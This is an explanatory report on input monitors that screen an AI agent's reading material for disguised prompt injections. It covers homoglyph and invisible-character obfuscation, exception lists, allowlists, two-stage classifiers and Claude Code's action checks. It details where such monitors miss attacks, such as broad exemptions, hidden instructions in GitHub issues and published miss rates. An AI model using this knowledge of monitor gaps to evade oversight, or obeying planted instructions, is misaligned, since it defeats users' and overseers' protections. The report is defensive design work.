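C is the set of characters that a program would otherwise allow in identifiers. The program keeps the characters in C that are also on Unicode's permitted list, then adds its own exceptions to form C′. For example, a laboratory's database might otherwise accept Latin letters, digits, the subscript ₂ and the micro sign µ in sample names. Neither ₂ nor µ is on the permitted list. If the laboratory makes ₂ an exception, its staff can enter H₂O but still not µg.

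This exception affects only one test, and the database can still check the name for mixed scripts and look-alikes.

Software makers can change the list of permitted characters and still claim to follow the standard if they publish a precise list of the characters they added or removed. They must do the same for changes to the confusables table. If they change the tests for mixed scripts, restriction levels or mixed numbers, they must describe exactly how their software behaves differently.

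A monitor's developers can define an exception by listing individual characters, as the mathematical profile for programming languages does, or by exempting every character with a given property, such as those Unicode classes as Technical. Using a property is quicker, but the Unicode Consortium may change which characters have it, so a routine update that nobody reviews could expand the exception.

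Exceptions for whole scripts carry a different risk. The Unicode Consortium describes limited-use scripts as common candidates for exceptions, but its confusables table covers look-alikes in those scripts less thoroughly.

Publishing the exceptions also reveals them to attackers. But it lets customers and outside testers examine them, and a developer may notice that an entry is too broad when writing it down. The duty to publish covers only the list, so the developer might add a reason and a review date to each entry.

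A rule about where a character may appear, like the one for the invisible joining characters, can limit an exception further. A program that allows joiners in other positions has to document those positions. More advanced software can also refuse a joiner wherever the text would look the same without it in common fonts. The writer still controls the text, but the exception then covers only joiners that make a visible difference.

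### Formats, languages and subjects

If a monitor skips formulas and code blocks because unusual characters are normal there, it also skips the prose in code comments and strings. A narrower exception would turn off only the mixed-script rule inside a code block, so the monitor would still search the block for instructions. It would then pass a line of Greek variables but could still flag a sentence addressed to the agent.

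Language and subject detectors depend on the writer's words, so their results are only as trustworthy as the text. A label for a whole document is also weak evidence about any one sentence in it. A Russian report may quote an English email, and a chemistry paper may end with a note about its funding.

Detecting a message's language is more useful for choosing a check than for skipping one. A monitor that recognises Russian could use a classifier trained on Russian text and drop the rules designed for English words. That classifier would then still check a message that a hostile writer had made to look Russian.

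The reader's language is better evidence in one respect, because the sender doesn't control the recipient's settings. In the discussion that wvsrk1lx opened at Mozilla, one participant wanted browsers to show Cyrillic domain names only to people whose settings included a language that uses Cyrillic, and argued that readable Cyrillic names were "worse than useless" for everyone else. Another replied that many people who read Cyrillic use the American English version of Windows, and that people use one another's computers.

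A third participant said that Microsoft's Edge asked users for permission the first time they encountered a name in a new character set. An agent's user could similarly tell a monitor which languages she works in. That would help the monitor choose suitable checks, but it would not make a stranger's Persian email any safer for a user who reads Persian.

### Firefox's list of approved domain endings

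Firefox once had an exception list that was hard to get onto. CircleID's *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs Spoofing* reported that the list began with 21 top-level domains (endings like .de or .jp). An ending qualified only if its registry had a published policy on permitted characters and a procedure to stop look-alike names from going to different owners. Firefox showed internationalized domain names under approved endings in their own script and all others in Punycode.

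Mozilla accepted applications only from registries. It checked their rules for preventing imitation and several times required changes before approving a domain ending. A small set of characters remained forbidden everywhere, including invisible ones and those that resemble the dots and slashes in a web address.

This strictness hurt honest owners of domains with unapproved endings. On Mozilla's support forum, Martin, who had a company website under .eu, learned that only a representative of the .eu registry could apply for approval. Another user suggested adding .eu to Firefox's settings by hand. Martin answered that a company could not ask its clients to change their browser settings.

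In 2012, Mozilla added script rules to Firefox for domain endings not on its list. It said the list had given "pretty good user protection", but internationalized domain names (IDNs) did not work under many endings, either because the registry had not applied or because Mozilla found its protections too weak. Mozilla also expected the list to become either a burden to maintain or badly out of date, because ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, was about to allow a large number of new endings.

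Mozilla kept the list alongside the new rules, partly to keep existing names working and partly to give registries with good policies more freedom. The security argument against the list came later, in Mozilla's *Eliminate the IDN TLD whitelist*, where Daniel Veditz pointed out that registries do not vet their customers' subdomains. Gervase Markham said these subdomains got a "free pass" under an approved ending. He thought this might be exploitable, but the discussion records no case of it.

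Mozilla had examined the registries carefully, but its exception also covered names that the registries never saw. Exempting a university's website from a monitor because the university checks its official pages would be the same mistake if students could also publish there.

Registries also have commercial interests. Early policy assumed that they would act in the best interest of their registrants and of the internet as a whole, according to *IDNA* (2024), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft also describes how some later business models made a domain more profitable the more names it registered. Someone who relies on another organisation's vetting therefore needs to know what that organisation gains by being lenient.

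Removing the list took time because Mozilla's engineers worried about legitimate names that only the exception kept readable. One was nam-việt.vn, a working Vietnamese address that Firefox would have displayed as Punycode. Unicode 8.0 solved that problem by classing Vietnamese accented letters as permitted, and Firefox 43 then switched the list off. Mozilla removed other settings in the same group in Firefox 131 because they made processing addresses less efficient even though they did nothing by default.

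### Chrome's smaller exemptions

Chrome's exemption for Cyrillic names is much narrower, because it turns off only the check for labels made entirely of look-alike letters. An early version (Chromium, 2017) skipped this check under every domain ending written outside ASCII, so even a Chinese or Arabic ending exempted a Cyrillic name. Later Chromium code exempts a name only if its ending contains a letter of the same script or is on a short list for that script. The Cyrillic list has eight endings: .bg, .by, .kz, .pyc, .ru, .su, .ua and .uz.

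Google's engineers chose these endings because they contain most of the Cyrillic domains. This criterion identifies where honest Cyrillic names are common, but it doesn't require anyone to vet registries or owners. The condition is therefore weaker than Firefox's was, but the exemption also removes fewer checks, since Chrome still checks these names for mixed scripts and compares them with popular domains.

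Like Firefox, Chrome ties some letters to particular domain endings. It accepts the Icelandic þ and ð only under .is, because Chromium's engineers thought they could be used to imitate b, p and o elsewhere.

Chrome also has exceptions to its full-page warning about look-alike sites. Chromium describes four.

| Chrome skips the warning if | Who controls the condition |
|---|---|
| The site is on Chrome's own list of domains | Google |
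| The user has engaged with the site enough | The user |
| The user has already clicked "Ignore" for the site | The user, usually only for the same tab |
| The address safely redirects to the site it resembles | The owner of the address |

The owner of a look-alike address can meet the last condition, but doing so sends visitors to the genuine site. A dishonest owner gains little from that, so Chrome doesn't need to identify the owner.

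The warning is meant for people who have reached the wrong site by mistake, and earlier visits are good evidence that a user meant to go there. Familiarity is weaker evidence for an input monitor, because a website or colleague the user knows well can still pass on text that somebody else wrote.

### Lists of trusted hosts in web security

The best measurements of source-based lists come from Content Security Policy (CSP), a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own code to run inside another organisation's web page. A site with CSP can send the browser a list of trusted hosts, and the browser then refuses code files from anywhere else. CSP is a second line of defence for when a mistake in the site lets an attacker insert code.

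In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found Content Security Policy (CSP) on nearly 1.7 million hosts, with 26,011 distinct policies. They used automated checks to test whether an attacker could bypass each policy.

| Group of policies | Number | Gave no effective protection | Had an unsafe host on the list |
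|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced policies meant to stop injected code | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Those without the most obvious blanket permissions | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The first two rows overstate how often the lists themselves failed. In the second row, 87.63% of policies also let pages run code written directly into them, which removes the protection whatever the list contains. The last row excludes policies with such permissions, so its 41.65% is the clearest measure of the lists' own failure rate.

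Weichselbaum and colleagues also report that 99.34% of hosts with CSP got no benefit against cross-site scripting. But about a million of those hosts ran one of five e-commerce applications, which shared only a few policies. Counting distinct policies rather than hosts is therefore a better way to estimate how often people write a policy that fails.

Site owners trusted well-known hosts that also served material an attacker could misuse, so these failures did not require anyone to cheat their way onto a list. Fourteen of the 15 most commonly listed hosts served such material. It was harmless where it was, so the companies running the hosts had little reason to remove it, and some may not have known about CSP.

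Long lists were much less safe than short ones. The median list had 12 hosts, and at that length the researchers could get round 94.8% of policies, while very short lists were still quite safe. A simple calculation gives a similar pattern. If a share *q* of hosts is unsafe and a site trusts *n* of them, the chance of trusting at least one unsafe host is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 22% of hosts were unsafe, a list of one would have a 22% chance of including an unsafe host, and a list of 12 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if only 1% were unsafe, the chance for a list of 12 would be about 11%. This calculation assumes that entries are independent, but in real lists they are not, because many lists include the same popular hosts.

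The study measured what attackers could do, but not how often they did it. Its automated search covered only some of the known problems, so the researchers treat their count of insecure lists as a lower bound.

Lists can also fail through neglect. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 highly ranked domains and found that even lists that seemed secure could fail because of expired or mistyped domains. A list of trusted sources therefore needs upkeep to stay secure, since an entry that was correct when someone added it may become dangerous after the domain changes hands.

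Weichselbaum and colleagues recommend approving individual scripts instead of hosts. A site can give each of its scripts a nonce, a single-use random value that an attacker cannot guess, or list the script's hash, a short value computed from its exact contents. The browser then runs only scripts with a matching nonce or hash.

A monitor could use hashes to recognize documents that a person has already reviewed. For example, a laboratory might approve a safety manual full of formulas and store its hash, so that its agents could read that exact file without another check. If anyone changed even one invisible character, the hash would no longer match and the monitor would check the file again. It is practically impossible to make a different file that matches the stored hash, but this method doesn't help with an email that nobody has read yet.

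### Lists of websites for AI agents

Developers of AI agents also use lists of websites, but these are mostly allowlists, which restrict the agent to the listed sites rather than loosening the monitor's checks as an exception list does. A developer could easily confuse the two and assume that pages from an approved site need no screening.

Exception lists do become a way around the monitor, because attackers can put text on approved sites. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* contains a good example. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has no internet access by default while working on cloud tasks. Users who turn access on can start with an empty list of allowed sites, choose a preset of 71 domains that programmers commonly need, or allow every site. The preset includes github.com, where programmers share code and report bugs, and OpenAI's own illustration of prompt injection is a GitHub bug report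 with hidden instructions in it.

GitHub belongs on the preset because programmers need it, but that is no reason to trust everything the public writes there. OpenAI maintains the preset and advises users to allow only the domains and types of request they need. For a monitor's exception list, who can add text to a site matters more than whether users need the site. A site where only staff publish is a better candidate than one that accepts comments, reviews or uploaded files.

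According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a guide to Claude's web tools, developers can list either the domains Claude may reach or those it may not. An entry for a domain covers any subdomains, so anyone who approves a domain also approves whoever runs its subdomains. A mid-2026 edition explains that the settings for one request can only tighten the organisation's list, so a careless setting in one program cannot undo a company-wide restriction.

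That edition also warns that look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic а in amazon.com, can defeat domain filters. It recommends using ASCII-only domain names where possible and regularly checking the list for suspicious characters. So the lists people write to control an agent need the same look-alike checks as the text the agent reads. By late November, Anthropic had removed this warning from the page, although the filtering feature remained.

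Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* suggests an allowlist as one protection against leaks of private data. Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains. The programmer Willison (2025) considers an allowlist much stronger than that rule, as long as none of the listed sites can be used to send data out. A site that meets this condition may still contain planted instructions, so the monitor has to check its pages too.

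### Verified users

A company can also relax its checks for people whose identity, employer and purpose it has verified. This suits filters that block dangerous subjects, such as the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5. A virologist may word a question exactly as someone planning harm would, and then only information about the person can separate the two. An unverified user cannot get the relaxed checks by rewording a request, and the company can withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. The company has to keep its records current, because people change jobs and lose control of accounts.

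Verification helps much less against planted instructions. The virologist didn't write most of the emails, papers and web pages that her agent reads, so her verified status isn't evidence that they are safe. If verification turned off all monitoring, she would be unprotected against instructions planted by strangers, even though her files may be more sensitive than most people's. Her exception should cover only the requests she types, and the monitor should still check tool results.

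Safe-sender lists for email have a similar limit. A mail system can confirm that a message came from a particular organisation's servers, but a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text without noticing anything wrong. Antivirus exclusions can also grow, because an administrator who excludes a folder for one harmless program also excludes every file that arrives there later.

### What people do without exceptions

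Refusing all exceptions can also weaken security, because users can often switch the filter off, which is a far larger exception. Leroy and Davis gave this reason for objecting to code editors that highlight every look-alike character. The CSP figures also support this. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that many sites allowed code written directly into their pages because they would otherwise have had to rewrite large parts of their software. Roth and colleagues surveyed site operators and found that many had given up after experiencing CSP's complexity, unaware that some parts of it were easy to use.

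A strict monitor can protect fewer people than a more lenient one if more users turn it off. Suppose a monitor without exceptions catches 95% of disguised instructions, but 30% of its users turn it off. If attacks fall evenly on all users, it stops 66.5% of them. A version with exceptions that catches 85%, but that only 5% of users turn off, stops about 81%. Developers would have to measure both the detection rate and how many people leave the monitor on, since a laboratory test of detection measures only the first.

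Users may switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. This is a good argument for exceptions, but it doesn't justify broad ones. An immunologist tired of alarms about TNFα needs the monitor to accept the Greek letter, not to ignore commands elsewhere in the same paper. If the monitor dropped the mixed-script alarm for that name but still searched the paper for instructions, she would no longer have that reason to switch it off.

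A broad exception can also be harder to notice than a check that has been turned off. The sites that allowed code written directly into their pages still had a policy, and their owners may have believed it protected them. A monitor should therefore record each text it skips, so that its owner can distinguish skipped texts from those that passed the check.

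## What should a monitor do with text it cannot classify?

Even with careful exceptions, a monitor will receive some text that it can't classify as legitimate or obfuscated, such as an email from a stranger that contains a formula. If it can only pass or block text, it must do one or the other even when suspicion is weak. Most of the designs that AI companies have described recently add a middle option, such as letting the text through on conditions or examining it more closely before deciding.

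### Responses short of blocking

The costs in this table are estimates based on how each response works.

| Response | Delay | Money | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the text with a note to the agent | Almost none | A few extra tokens | Nobody new reads the text |
| List the unusual characters and their code points | Almost none | More tokens for each character listed | Nobody new reads the text |
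| Limit what the agent may do afterwards | None until the agent tries something off limits | A check on each risky action | Little change if the check runs on the same system |
| Send the text to a stronger model | Usually seconds | A second, larger model run | Another system, perhaps another company's, receives the text |
| Ask the user | Until the user answers | The user's time and attention | Little change, since the material is usually the user's |
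| Hold the text for a reviewer | Minutes to days | The reviewer's pay | A stranger may read private mail |

Claude Code adds notes of this kind to suspicious text, telling the agent to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the check that adds them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside firm ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models whose set-up combined the notes with a check on actions. The effect of the notes is hard to isolate, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without either protection.

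A note can also state facts instead of a suspicion, for example that the last letter of TNFα is U+03B1, the Greek small letter alpha. The agent still receives the original text. On a Russian page, a list of every non-Latin letter would be longer than the page, so the note should cover only characters that don't fit the text around them. No published test appears to have measured whether such lists help an agent.

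Limiting the agent's actions works even if the monitor never classifies the text. Claude Code has a separate classifier that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text that the tools return. If a file tells the agent to post a user's passwords to a website, the classifier checks only the posting, which the user never requested, regardless of whether the file was full of Greek letters.

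When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to only one retry. A developer could also restrict the agent further after it reads doubtful text, such as by letting it summarise an email but not send one, though hostile text could still distort the summary.

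Asking the user may offer little protection, because people approve most routine requests. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic check. But Claude Code's ordinary users also approve 97% of permission requests.

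The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that a monitor should ask users rarely, and about something they can judge. For example, "This email asks me to change the payee. Did you expect that?" is a better question than "Does the character U+0430 belong in the third line?"

Human review takes too long to use for routine uncertain cases. In the earlier example of a million inputs, the monitor raised 10,094 alarms, of which 95 were correct. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would need about 168 hours to find those 95, and would spend nearly all of that time reading harmless correspondence.

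### Two-stage filters

A two-stage filter checks every text with a method that uses little compute and sends only the doubtful ones to a more capable model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, which used a low-compute layer to discard most negative examples.

If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per text, the capable model costs *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a share *r* of texts, the average cost per text is

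*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The first version used one classifier for user input and another for Claude's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests, and that an updated one raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later reported that the first version required 23.7% more computation.

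*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a rebuilt version of that system with three successors, all of which evaluate Claude's answer together with the request.

| System | Computing cost, with the rebuilt first version as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt first version | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier for everything | 150 | 0.038% |
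| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger classifier's compute is 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Any further large saving therefore had to come from the first stage.

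The last system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Claude computes a large set of internal numbers for each token, and the probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. Since Claude has to compute the numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token does not get a whole text flagged.

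The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The final score for that traffic combined the two stages, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the system.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation. But their own rebuilt version of the first generation refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the two-stage design. The final system also refused slightly more than the one before it. These rates include justified refusals, so they are not quite false-positive rates. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores.

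The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This is the paper's most relevant finding for specialists, but it is reported in a single sentence with no figure. In a two-stage system, a flag from the probe leads to a second reading rather than an immediate refusal, but scientists would still wait longer and have more of their text examined.

OpenAI's filter for biological misuse sends even more specialist text to the second stage, because its first stage only checks whether the subject is biology. A reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google system that, according to *Exstill*, passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model. The system makes fewer errors than the larger model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part of building it was making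 a probe that worked on short inputs also work on long ones, which matters for a monitor that reads whole papers.

Claude Code's check on actions also has two stages, and Anthropic published error rates for each. The fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. The other stage receives the same input but generates reasoning before its answer.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
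|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

This filter blocks an action only if both stages object, so the second stage can remove false alarms from the fast first stage but cannot catch anything it missed. The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had stopped, but it also let through about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

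If a second stage did equally well on the alarms in the million-input example, it would cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 470 and keep about 84 of the 95 correct ones. Most alarms would still be false, but about one in seven would be correct, up from one in 106.

None of these filters was built to find disguised characters, so their error rates may not apply to that task. A monitor's owner could estimate what the first stage misses by sending a small random sample of unflagged text to the stronger model.

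A probe also needs access to the model's internal activations. A developer who rents a model from another company usually lacks this access and would have to use a small separate classifier for the first stage.

### When the original and the converted copy disagree

A monitor that already makes a plain-letter copy for comparison can use how the copy differs from the original as another signal, which takes little extra compute. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, tested this on detectors of machine-written text. Their method normalises a text and measures how far the result is from the original. One measure is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Other measures compare the vocabulary, word order and meaning of the two versions. The classifier receives these measurements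 together with the original text and learns how much weight to give them.

The table compares this method with the same type of classifier trained on altered texts but without the measurements. It shows the share of machine-written texts each caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

| Alteration | Without the measurements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
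| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |

The gain on look-alike letters is large, but the test was small. The researchers set aside a tenth of the collection for testing. It has 1,087 human-written texts, so the test included about 109 unaltered human texts, and a 1% false-positive rate amounts to roughly one document. The gain on paraphrases is puzzling, because replacing unusual characters would not change a reworded sentence. All the texts were in English, and Teja and colleagues say they did not test specialised writing such as scientific papers.

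In the training set that the paper describes for the classifier's simpler version, only the machine-written texts were altered. If the other version was trained on the same set, it could also have learned to treat altered text as machine-written.

Shill and Nandi show how misleading this can be. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector Binoculars scored 0.85 on ordinary text, but 0.99 when the machine-written texts contained invisible characters and the human ones did not. Disguising the text seemed to make it easier to detect, presumably because Binoculars was reacting to the invisible characters.

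A monitor that treated any difference between a text and its folded copy as proof of disguise would also mistake specialist text for obfuscation. The small folding table that Shill and Nandi used, which replaces look-alike characters with Latin letters, changes two of the six letters in the disguised "paypal" but four of the six in the ordinary Russian word Москва. The folded copy can also contain errors. Their table restored only 31% of the altered documents exactly, largely because it lacked one Cyrillic look-alike of the capital I, although the rest were nearly identical to the originals.

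The copy's content is probably more informative than how much it differs from the original. If the copy includes a readable command that the monitor did not find in the original, a stronger model should read both versions, but there is little reason to look further if the only change is "10−5" in place of "10⁻⁵". This rule is a judgement, since nobody appears to have tested it on an input monitor.

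### One factor among several, and the "soft no"

The Unicode Consortium advises treating a flag as one factor among several when looking up names, and this advice suits a monitor too. Another factor might be a listing by a service that tracks dangerous websites. When someone registers a new name, a flag can lead to a "soft no", which the person can appeal by supplying more information. The Consortium kept this advice unchanged in version 18.0.

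The Consortium's rules for email addresses suggest a different response at each stage to an address that fails the same checks:

- At registration, the provider can refuse the address or allow an appeal.
- If the address appears in ordinary text, the program does not turn it into a clickable link.
- If it appears in an incoming message, the program marks it with a wavy underline.

Refusing an address at registration does little harm, because the person can choose another. But someone receiving a message has no control over the sender's address, so Unicode Consortium guidance suggests marking the address rather than rejecting the message. A monitor that reads incoming documents is in the recipient's position.

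An appeal is possible only if someone knows about the refusal, so the monitor has to notify the user of what it withheld and why. It also has to keep the original, because the converted copy may have lost the disputed characters. If the appeal succeeds, the monitor could accept that exact file in future or replace the faulty check with a narrower one, but it should not exempt everything by the same author.

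Users should not be able to quickly overturn every refusal. In its automatic mode, Claude Code will not approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. The user has to leave that mode or run the command personally. This kind of rule is better suited to actions with serious consequences than to text containing an unusual letter.

### Two harmless texts, one sequence of checks

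These responses can form a single sequence, which the following two texts go through. The first is from an invented physics abstract:

> Light of photon energy hν heats a 5 μg sample and changes its density by dρ. The relative error is below 10⁻⁵.

The other is an invented support ticket in Russian, with Latin product names:

> После обновления Windows компьютер не видит принтер LaserPro через USB-кабель. Пришлите, пожалуйста, новый драйвер.

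It means "Since the Windows update, the computer does not detect the LaserPro printer over the USB cable. Please send a new driver." The detector and model results in the table are assumptions, while the character results follow from the published rules.

| Step | Physics abstract | Russian ticket | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for instructions in the original | No request, but an uncertain score | Finds a request | Evidence from tests on other kinds of text |
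| 2. Check each word for confusing mixtures of scripts | Flags hν and dρ | Flags nothing | A published rule, with no measured error rate on prose |
| 3. Search converted copies for a hidden command | Finds none | Finds none | Judgement, with indirect evidence from AI-text detectors |
| 4. Send doubtful text to a stronger model | Finds ordinary physics | Finds an ordinary request, but cannot tell whether to grant it | Evidence from filters built for other purposes |
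| 5. Pass the original, with limits on actions if doubt remains | Passes without limits | Passes, and the agent may draft a reply | Evidence for checking actions, judgement about when to tighten limits |
| 6. Ask a person if the agent wants to exceed the limits | Not needed | Ask before sending anything | Evidence that people overlook routine prompts, judgement about when to ask |

In the abstract, step 2 flags hν and dρ but passes the visibly mixed μg, as it would in program code. In step 3, NFKC changes the two superscript characters, and folding turns hν into "hv" and dρ into "dp". Only four characters differ, and neither copy contains a command. The flags and the uncertain score still justify one more reading, which requires an extra model run. The stronger model receives the original text and the reasons for the flags, identifies the notation and clears the text. The agent then receives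 10⁻⁵ and the Greek letters exactly as the physicist wrote them.

The ticket raises no alarm in step 2, because the hyphen separates USB from кабель and every other word uses one script. NFKC leaves the text unchanged, but folding scrambles it. Even a table limited to the letters а, е, о, р and с would change 29 of the ticket's 79 Cyrillic letters. A rule based on how much folding changes the text would treat this ordinary complaint as far more suspicious than the abstract. A search for English commands finds nothing in the scrambled copy.

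The ticket is hard to classify because of its meaning. It asks for something, as nearly all support tickets do, and a detector trained to find instructions may react to that. A stronger model can confirm that the request is normal for a customer, but whether the company should send this person a driver depends on its policy. Limiting the agent's actions therefore matters more here than analysing the text further. The agent can look up the driver on the company's public site and draft a reply, which a staff member approves before it goes out. If the company already offers the driver to everyone, it could let the agent send the link without approval and leave staff free to review requests such as refunds or account changes.
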